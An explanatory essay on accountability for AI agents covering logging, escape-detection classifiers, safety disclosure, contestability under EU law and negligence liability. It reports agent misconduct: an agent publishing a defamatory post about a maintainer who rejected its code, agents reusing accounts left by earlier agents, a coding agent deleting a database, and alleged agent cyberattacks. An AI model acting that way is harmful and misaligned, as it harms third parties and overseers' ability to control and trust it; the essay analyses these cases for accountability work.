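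Activity logs record what an agent did, with which tools and on whose behalf. An investigation is almost impossible without them, though they don't prevent anything. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. To be useful to outsiders, a log also has to be searchable using the information they have. The Philadelphia police could have given Anthropic the exact minute of the submission, 11:27 p.m., if they had known whom to ask.

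Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories as they happen. It looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is practical only if false alarms are rare. Claude was meant to have web access when it wrote to the police, so a monitor for escapes would have had nothing to flag.

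### What the AI Agent Index finds

Outsiders struggle to find out which of these measures a given agent has. The newest AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, lists 13 with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers have published safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of those 13: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries on safety had no public information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* notes that 23 of the 30 had no published third-party test results.

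Agents with a lot of freedom can be hard to interrupt. The AI Agent Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale, where the user of a level 4 agent mainly approves its actions and the user of a level 5 agent mainly observes. It places browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at these two levels and finds that they offer limited ways to intervene during a task. Business agents start at level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them but run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, so a manager who saw an agent only at the design stage could easily underestimate how much it will do alone.

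The products also change quickly. Of the 30 agents, 24 were new or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, so a safety evaluation may describe a version that people no longer use.

### Privacy and control of the records

Good records of an agent's work also record people's lives in detail. A personal agent's log might contain its user's emails, purchases, medical appointments and arguments with a landlord. It would also contain the landlord's messages, although the landlord never agreed to be recorded. The petition agent's log would hold thousands of supporters' names and political opinions, which would be useful to an opponent and, in some countries, dangerous for the supporters.

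Identifiers raise a similar problem. If every agent carried a permanent identifier linked to its user, websites could combine their records to track that person across the internet. An identifier could instead contain only the responsible company's name and a case number. The company would look up the user only if someone showed good reason, much as police can trace a car's owner from a number plate but other drivers can't.

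These records also tend to accumulate with a few companies, because nearly all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If all three kept full logs, they would have an unusually detailed view of what people and businesses were doing, and outsiders would depend on them for evidence about those companies' products.

A pilot programme described by Anthropic is an example of that dependence. The company analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations for researchers at Stanford, another 250,000 for researchers at Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed each analysis beforehand, and it paid for all of them. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The programme excluded customers on team and enterprise plans and those who build on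 Anthropic's models through its API.

These are reasonable protections, and the arrangement lets researchers study questions they otherwise couldn't. But it excludes much of the business use of agents, and the company decides who gets access, which makes it a poor way to investigate a developer that doesn't want scrutiny.

Operators could reduce the conflict by keeping the logs themselves and handing over only the part that concerns a complaint. Logs could also record that the agent emailed a certain address without storing the text, and companies could delete most logs after a fixed time. Each option makes some investigations harder. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have found the January incident.

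### Agents that interact

Even complete logs of every agent can fail to show what happens between them. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by around 27%, and the higher one eventually passed $23 million. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23 million in about 52 rounds.

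These were simple pricing programs and nobody was hurt, but the case shows how two sensible rules can combine to produce an absurd result. Each seller's log would have shown the price climbing as instructed. Neither log was enough to explain why, because each contained only that seller's rule.

AI agents can interact in less mechanical ways. Suppose the petition agent is not allowed to email people who have unsubscribed from the campaign. It asks an agent at a friendly charity to share the petition, and that agent emails the charity's supporters, including many who had unsubscribed from the campaign. Neither agent has broken its instructions, but the petition still reaches people who asked the campaign not to contact them. Only someone with both mailing lists could spot the problem.

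Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. If a popular personal agent misreads a shop's refund policy, the shop could receive ten thousand mistaken requests in a morning, even though each user's log would show only one polite request.

So far, there is little direct evidence of serious harm from interacting agents. Anthropic found that each of its four incidents involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with others. The clearest warning comes from AISI, where later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. Someone reading only a later agent's log would see it sign in to an account it had not created.

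The organisations that agents deal with may sometimes be better placed than any operator to notice such patterns. Amazon could see both prices, and the shop could see all ten thousand refund requests. These organisations would need a quick way to report what they saw to the companies behind the agents, and the agents' messages would have to identify those companies.

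## Contesting what an agent has done

Suppose the petition agent tells 4,000 supporters that a councillor voted to close a hospital ward, when she had abstained. She wants a correction. If a bank had refused her a loan, she would at least know where to begin. The bank would have written to her, and she could ask for its reasons, complain, take the complaint to an ombudsman and perhaps still get the loan.

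The bank's customer has the six things a successful challenge needs. She knows that something happened, can point to a decision, and can find out the reasons for it. Someone must answer her, a forum can hear the dispute, and she may get a remedy. An agent can leave the councillor with none of the six.

### How an agent can block a challenge

The email went to supporters, so the councillor will hear about it only if one of them mentions it. Large organisations can also be slow to find out. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government took almost twelve weeks to learn what agents had done to them. Someone an agent leaves out, such as a job applicant whose message it never passed on, may never find out.

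There may also be no single decision for her to dispute. One sub-agent might have found a report of the council meeting, and another might have shortened "abstained on the vote to close the ward" to "vote to close the ward" in a note. The main agent might then have used that note to write the email weeks later. No person or program would have decided to accuse her falsely. If the campaigners correct only the email, the note stays in the agent's storage and the claim may return in a later email.

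She could ask the agent why it acted but, as in the PocketOS case, its answer may not describe what caused the action. Even its chain of thought would probably not mention the faulty summary, because the agent treated the summary as fact.

The councillor has never dealt with the campaign group, and may not connect it with the email if the agent signed with an invented name. Once she finds the group, its members can truthfully say that none of them wrote the claim, and refer her to the company that made the agent. She needs someone to take responsibility for the claim even to get it corrected, and seeking damages raises further questions.

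Her complaint may then go to an inbox that the agent manages. A complaint is an obstacle for an agent trying to collect signatures, as the malware warning was for the AISI agent.

Even sympathetic campaigners can't unsend 4,000 emails. They can write to the same people again if the agent kept the list, but by then some recipients will have forwarded the claim and others will have signed because of it. A bank can reconsider a loan application, so a right to object afterwards helps its customer more than it helps the councillor.

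### European rights to explanation and review

European law offers some help, but lawmakers designed it for cases like the loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It generally prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

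The EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a score to a lender, which then refused an applicant a loan. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, since the agency would owe her nothing under Article 22 and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

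In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

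Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, so it probably does not cover the petition agent. It does not include a right to have the decision reversed.

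All of these provisions have been under revision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have rewritten Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider privacy package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 still applies.

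A separate package amends the AI Act. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the May agreement on a new timetable for the rules on high-risk systems, which the Commission had proposed delaying to as late as December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement would also set dates for the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk rules and will have little effect until they apply.

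### Whether an agent's intermediate steps are decisions

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to sort 200 applications for a flat. The agent looks up each applicant's references, drops 150 people whose references it can't confirm, and sends the landlord a shortlist of five. The landlord picks one.

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, dropping the 150 applications probably counts as a decision, because the landlord relies on it completely and losing out on a home can be serious. The landlord's final choice doesn't change this, since he never looked at those applications. Under European data protection guidance, token human involvement also does not take a decision outside Article 22.

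It is harder to say whether the agent's choice of where to look for references is a decision. That choice may determine who gets dropped, but it affects nobody by itself. An applicant would probably have to challenge her exclusion and use her right to an explanation to find out about the search. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling should help her, because the procedure actually applied to her data arguably includes where the agent looked. But neither ruling concerned an agent, so it remains unclear how far back through an agent's steps these rights apply.

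The councillor is in a weaker position than the applicant. The email damages her reputation but doesn't decide whether she gets a loan, a job or a flat, so it fits Article 22 badly. She would have to rely on other law, such as defamation or the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

### What it means to contest a decision

Article 22 doesn't spell out how contesting a decision works. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, modelled on due process. They classify possible versions of this right by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it focuses on procedure or also gives people substantive rights. A precise rule, such as a duty to send a correction within two days to everyone who received the original, would help the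 councillor more than a general right to contest.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied submissions from people and organisations to Australia's consultation on a proposed AI ethics framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability was, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and imagined it as similar to existing ways of challenging human decisions. This is a natural starting point, but it assumes the person can find a decision-maker to appeal to.

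In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues ask developers to design systems so that people can dispute what they do. Their framework includes ways for people to control automated decisions, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that outsiders can use to scrutinise the system. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use to demand that a particular decision be revoked. They treat whether the system should be used at all as a separate question that requires different evidence. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. In the councillor's case, the council's minutes would probably be enough to do both.

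Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability formally and distinguish it from recourse. Recourse means telling a person what to change after a refusal, such as paying off a debt before applying again, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Contestability starts from the presumption that the refusal may have been wrong.

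Let y be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank can't observe y, so it estimates the probability of repayment from her data and lends if the estimate is above a threshold τ. This gives three versions of the decision:

- normatively correct: d* = y
- epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- actual: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here x is her true data and p(x) is the true probability that someone with that data repays. The bank has only the data on file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. A decision is normatively contestable if d̂ differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂ differs from d.

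An applicant refused by a bank's model can show that her file contains an error and that the model would approve her with the correct data. She can also offer relevant information that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay. Or she can point to disagreement between equally good models. If the bank could have trained 20 such models, of which 14 would refuse her and six would approve her, the estimated chance that her refusal was wrong is at least 30%. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to trust its chosen model more than the others. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence.

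The definition ties a challenge to the decision-maker's aims. This works for the bank, which loses money if it refuses people who would have repaid, but less well for the petition agent, because a false claim about the councillor might bring in more signatures. The councillor needs a standard independent of the agent's goal, such as a rule against false statements about named people. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain open in cases where the two sides' interests conflict.

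### What counterfactual explanations can support

A counterfactual explanation describes how a result would have changed if the person's data had been different, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court suggested that such information might be enough for the customer.

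The explanation may still be a poor basis for a challenge. Suppose it shows that the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this establishes at most that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the bank may have been right about her and wrong about the other applicant. The small difference may also justify treating them differently, as it does between applicants aged 17 and 18.

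Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would still have to show that his condition lowered the score and had little to do with how well he could do the job.

An applicant can also receive a counterfactual explanation that is true but useless. If the employer tells her that a PhD would have got her the job, she still doesn't know whether her race or sex counted against her. To rule out discrimination, she would need to test those characteristics separately and together. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which explanation to give can easily avoid embarrassing ones.

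Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They limit the number because answers to unlimited questions could reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. For a simple mistake in the file, they recommend just showing people their records.

Replays like those Anthropic ran of its own incidents could serve the same purpose for agents. The campaigners could restart the petition agent just before it wrote the email, with the note corrected to "abstained", and see whether the accusation disappeared. They would need to do this several times, since the agent may act differently on each run. The councillor can't run the replays herself, because she has neither the transcript nor access to the agent.

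### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh had to contest an agent's action with hardly any of this help. Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the case, that this was routine because the project requires a human who understands each change. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

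The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past work and looked up personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code, so Shambaugh was at least notified of it.

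Shambaugh spent hours the same day drafting a public reply, hoping to establish the true story before the false one spread. He thinks this worked, but calls himself unusually well prepared. He had recognised the author as an agent, so he didn't fear an angry stranger, and he had already removed his personal information from data brokers. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

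The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. After he complained publicly, the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh could get that correction within days because the article had a known publisher that cared about its reputation, whereas he did not know who was running MJ Rathbun.

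Shambaugh asked readers for forensic tools to find out how the agent had been working. One reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's GitHub activity. The fuller record Shambaugh then compiled shows the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The agent later posted an apology, as The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports, but kept proposing changes to other projects.

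The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a social experiment and denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had mostly supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

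The statement included SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and allowed the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh notes that the file is mild compared with the elaborate prompts people usually need to make a model misbehave.

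He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent's posts read like AI text and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. The apology and the lack of further attacks also fit poorly with a deliberate trolling campaign.

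Others were more sceptical. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, nobody could know from the available information whether the agent had acted alone. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* described a mix of generated text and human intervention as likely.

The 59 hours are good evidence that software was running the account, but weak evidence that the operator was uninvolved in the hour or two around the attack, when one short message would have been enough to order it. The operator's denial is also weak evidence by itself, because the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their part. The agent's own account doesn't settle the matter either, since in one comment it referred to guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself. Probably nobody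 ordered the attack, but the operator's messages and the history of SOUL.md would be much better evidence, and outsiders have no reliable copy of either.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to everyone else whether the operator ordered the agent's actions or the agent acted on its own, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. It matters more to someone seeking a remedy, who may need the operator to withdraw the order in the first case and to supervise the agent properly in the second.

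In Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a March 2026 interview, Shambaugh says he does not consider the post libellous. To sue, he would first have had to identify the operator, which he expected would require subpoenas to GitHub and then Google. He did get a partial remedy by asking the operator to shut the agent down, after which its account went quiet. Pixel Envy says the agent deleted the post, but Shambaugh says it stayed up after the apology.

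### Objecting before the agent acts

Shambaugh would have had far less to contest if someone had reviewed the post before it went online. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a system for this kind of review, although it deals with labelling sensors in heating and cooling equipment, where a wrong label can send a technician to repair a part that works.

In this design, specialist agents argue for and against each possible label. Every argument cites a source and has a base score from 0 to 1. A human reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the software recalculates the result each time. Nothing takes effect until the review ends, and the system keeps a record of everything, including the rejected arguments.

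Arguments on the same side support each other and attack those on the other side. The software repeatedly updates the strength of each argument:

new strength = sig(base score + 0.3 × total strength of supporters − 0.3 × total strength of attackers)

The function sig(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Once the strengths stop changing, the software subtracts the total strength of the opposing arguments from that of the supporting ones for each option, then selects the option with the highest result.

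In the councillor's case, the claim that she voted for closure might have one supporting argument, based on the agent's note, with a base score of 0.8, and one opposing argument, based on the council's minutes, with a base score of 0.6. The supporting argument settles at a strength of about 0.65 and the opposing one at about 0.60, a margin of 0.05 in favour of the claim. If a campaigner checks the minutes and rejects the supporting argument, the margin falls to −0.65. Halving that argument's base score would lower the margin only to −0.05, so rejecting an argument has a much larger effect than doubting it.

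An auditor can recalculate the choice from the stored arguments without running a model again, so the recorded arguments are the ones that determined the result. Nobody can guarantee that about an explanation the agent gives afterwards. The record doesn't show why an agent made an argument or gave it a score of 0.8. Akhtar and Freeman, who work for a database company and an equipment maker, chose the scores in their main example by hand and have not shown that the method improves decisions.

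The reviewer also works for the operator. To protect the councillor, the campaign would have to let her add an argument, or at least ask her about the claim before sending it. No one could do this for each of an agent's 1,400 actions, but it would be reasonable to do it for accusations against named people.

Operators can also make actions easier to undo. Software could hold each mass email for an hour, keep deleted files for a week, and save posts as drafts until a person publishes them. A delay gives people time to object even if nobody predicted the problem, but holding an email only helps if someone looks at it within the hour.

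### Whether agents could be easier to challenge than officials

Human decisions are also hard to contest. An official who refuses a permit may not remember the case a year later, or may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Nobody can rerun the official's decision with a different name on the form to see whether the answer changes.

An investigator could do almost exactly that with an agent, if the operator has kept the log and the same version of the model, by replaying the decision 100 times with one name and 100 times with another. Huang and Grote discuss critics who worry that rights to explanation hold software to a higher standard than traditional decision-makers. A higher standard may be reasonable, because keeping a log takes far less effort than having an official write down every thought.

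But the operator usually holds the log and may have an incentive not to keep it. Companies also retire old models, which makes an exact replay impossible. An agent that switched between several models, as MJ Rathbun did, would be especially hard to reconstruct. A court can question an official under oath, but not a model. Agents will be easier to challenge than officials only if operators have to keep their logs and give complainants the parts that concern them.

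## Legal responsibility for harm that nobody foresaw

A complete log can show that an agent harmed someone, but the victim gets compensation only if a person or company is legally responsible. The agent can't be responsible, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Where no contract covers the harm, victims usually have to rely on negligence, the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Negligence depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which in court means that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. An operator who gives an agent a goal may have no idea what it will do.

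### An agent that defames a rival

A catering firm tells an agent to win a contract for school meals. The agent emails the school and falsely claims that the firm's main rival failed a hygiene inspection. The school drops the rival, which loses £50,000 in profit. Nobody at the catering firm asked for the claim or saw it before it went out.

The rival would probably sue for defamation first, because it would not generally have to prove carelessness. It would have to show that the firm was responsible for publishing the claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers chaired by a senior judge, addressed this point in July 2026 in a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel would ask whether the firm "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The firm is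 more likely to have done so if someone reviewed the text beforehand, or if it used the AI to make public statements as part of its business. A private email that nobody checked is a harder case, so the rival might also claim negligence. It would then have to establish duty, breach, causation and remoteness.

The rival must first show that the firm owed it a duty of care. Harm to a competitor is an obvious result of lying to a customer who is choosing between two bids, but foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty. English courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, and of letting claimants use negligence to avoid the limits of defamation law. The rival could well lose on this point. It would have a better chance if the agent had damaged its property, for example by switching off its freezers and ruining its stock.

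Breach means that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. American judges sometimes express this with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If there was a 1% chance that the agent would tell a damaging lie about a competitor during the bid, the expected loss was 0.01 × £50,000 = £500. P is the chance of any such lie, so the firm did not need to predict one about a hygiene inspection. Checking every email that named a competitor might have cost £60 in staff time. If that would have caught most of the lies, the firm was careless not to do it. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula.

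To prove causation, the rival has to show that it would probably have avoided the loss if the firm had been careful. But a reviewer might have believed the claim and let it through, or the school might have dropped the rival anyway. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the UKJT statement, explains that a court can treat the victim's evidence more generously if the defendant failed to keep relevant records. The parties could also run simulations to see whether a different instruction or safeguard would have prevented the email.

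The remoteness rule limits compensation to foreseeable kinds of loss. A lost contract is clearly a foreseeable kind of loss, since the agent's whole task was to win the contract.

The developer of the underlying model is harder to sue. The UKJT thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses, because the model can be used in so many ways. A company that sells an agent specifically for winning contracts is more exposed to liability, since false claims about competitors are an obvious risk of that work. The UKJT also suggests that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already issued updates to fix risks. A&O Shearman still expects that withholding an update would usually be riskier for a developer than issuing one.

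If the developer did owe a duty, the rival would have to show that it failed to test for dishonesty in competitive tasks, or ignored what the tests found. On causation, the developer could blame the caterer's instructions and lack of checks. Mishcon de Reya describes a partial answer in English law. When several careless parties contribute to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient alone, showing that each "materially contributed" to the damage may be enough to establish causation. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI. The test for remoteness would be the same as for the caterer.

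Sometimes the operator is the victim, as PocketOS was when its coding agent deleted its database. A court can then reduce the damages to reflect the operator's own carelessness. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the UKJT's examples of such carelessness, in which a user ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. An English court might well also find a company careless if it left a powerful access token where its agent could find it.

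### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody would be responsible for some of the harms caused by machines that learn. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) sets out his argument. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but they cannot predict or control what a learning machine will do. It therefore seems unfair to blame them, and equally unfair to blame the user, who knows even less. Society must then either ban such machines or accept what Matthias called a responsibility gap.

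The legal scholar Andrew Selbst makes a similar argument about negligence. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), he proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Reed and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is scattered. The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it or that the caterer has a school contract, and the caterer doesn't know about the model's failures.

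In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain why agents make legal responsibility for unforeseen harm harder to assign than earlier AI did. They call an agent's behaviour fluid because it is partly random, changes as the user interacts with it, and adapts to new settings. Courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls the output or the manufacturer can foresee how people will use the product. For example, someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot can read it before signing, and the maker of a diagnostic tool knows how doctors will use it. With an agent, both the user's control and the manufacturer's foresight are weak.

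They identify two other dangers besides Matthias's gap. One is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the blame falls on the nearest person even though they had little control. At the catering firm, that person might be the junior employee who started the agent. The other is an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which a company profits from an agent's work but escapes liability because nobody can trace the harm to a decision the company made.

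Mukherjee and Chang conclude that courts should stop trying to separate human contributions from machine ones. That makes more sense for copyright, which they also discuss, than for negligence. The rival needs to show that the firm skipped a reasonable precaution that would have stopped the email, and it can do so without knowing whether the lie about the inspection came from the prompt, the model's training or a misread web page. In a second article, *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang develop a more conventional approach, in which a court examines an agent's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the choices people made when they built and used it.

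### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The main reply to the gap argument is that many courts ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. The House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

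*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so operators know or ought to know about such risks. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the operator. The UKJT similarly considers a developer or operator highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

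This defeats the catering firm's most natural excuse. An agent published false accusations against Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, and since then few operators could plausibly say they had no reason to expect similar behaviour. Prosecutors and regulators can use the same reasoning against developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls that attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choices about testing. The court has yet to rule on that allegation.

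The reply is weaker where it is unclear how broadly to describe the harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and burned a wharf. On the evidence, the ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire. They would have lost if the judges had treated all damage to the wharf as one kind of harm.

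Agents will produce many disputes like this. Suppose the caterer's agent broke into a hospital's computers to see what the hospital paid for meals. If a court called this "harm from an agent exceeding its instructions", which is foreseeable for almost any agent, operators would be responsible for nearly everything. They would be responsible for almost nothing if the court called it "a catering agent breaking into a hospital", which almost nobody would foresee. A sensible court would probably choose a description in between, such as "unauthorised access to other people's systems", but operators can't yet be sure.

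A firm can also take reasonable care and still cause foreseeable harm. The caterer might have tested the agent, banned claims about competitors and checked every email, only for the agent to make the same claim through the school's online contact form. The rival would suffer the same harm, but its negligence claim would probably fail because the caterer had been careful. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UKJT statement, told the Law Gazette that harm after reasonable deployment was one of the liability gaps people had raised. Another was proof of causation, but he considers that gap more theoretical than real because courts have found ways to handle it in other difficult cases.

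### Four other ways to assign the loss

Negligence law leaves some victims without compensation even when no AI is involved, because careful people also cause accidents. But when an employee causes the harm, the victim can often make the employer pay without proving that the employer was careless. The main proposals for AI agents would also reduce or remove the need to prove carelessness.

| Approach | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Incentive |
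|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if extended to AI | The operator | The agent did wrong while doing the operator's work | Supervise agents closely, unless giving up control avoids liability |
| Strict liability | The developer or operator, as the law specifies | The agent caused the harm | Reduce risk, and use agents less where they are dangerous |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect caused a type of damage that the law covers | Design, test and update products more carefully |
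| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, funded by premiums | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | Reduce risk to get a lower premium, if the insurer can measure it |

**Agency law** covers people who act on behalf of others, and it has already dealt with a case very like the caterer's. A salesman for an Australian life insurer slandered a rival company while selling policies. The High Court of Australia (1931) held the insurer liable because he was speaking as its representative. The insurer was liable even though his contract explicitly forbade such remarks, according to a later judgment quoted on vLex's page for *Colonial Mutual Life Assurance Society Ltd v Producers and Citizens Co-Operative Assurance* (1931).

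The caterer's rival can't simply rely on that case. In the UKJT's view, one party can be liable for another's wrong only if the other is a legal person, which an AI is not. A firm might therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing a salesman with an agent that tells the same lies. That difference is hard to justify, since the firm benefits just as much and the rival suffers the same loss. The exception is certain duties that an organisation cannot delegate. A hospital that owes its patients such a duty could be liable for a faulty AI diagnosis even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

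In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws ideas from agency law but warns against copying it. A principal's liability usually depends on how much control it has over the agent, so operators could avoid liability by supervising their agents less. He suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He finds more promise in an American rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents.

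**Strict liability** makes the defendant pay for harm however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) favours it for high-risk and general-purpose AI, partly because judges know less than developers about what level of care is reasonable. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that providers should bear more liability than operators when the providers know more about how a system was trained and tested. In the caterer's case, this would move much of the cost to a company better able to prevent similar false emails.

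Under strict liability, a small operator could face ruinous claims for harm it had no practical way to prevent. Blycha and colleagues warn that this would deter people from using agents unless they could manage and insure the risk. Mukherjee and Chang would reduce liability for companies that followed good practice in testing and monitoring. That would reward precautions, but it would bring back the argument about how much care is enough, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

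Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to compensate victims, though it doesn't decide who is at fault. Britain already uses it for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was responsible. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) surveys a more radical proposal, in which the vehicles would become legal persons with their own compulsory insurance. It also discusses another author who would keep ordinary negligence rules for the vehicles, arguing that treating them like human drivers would make the law more certain.

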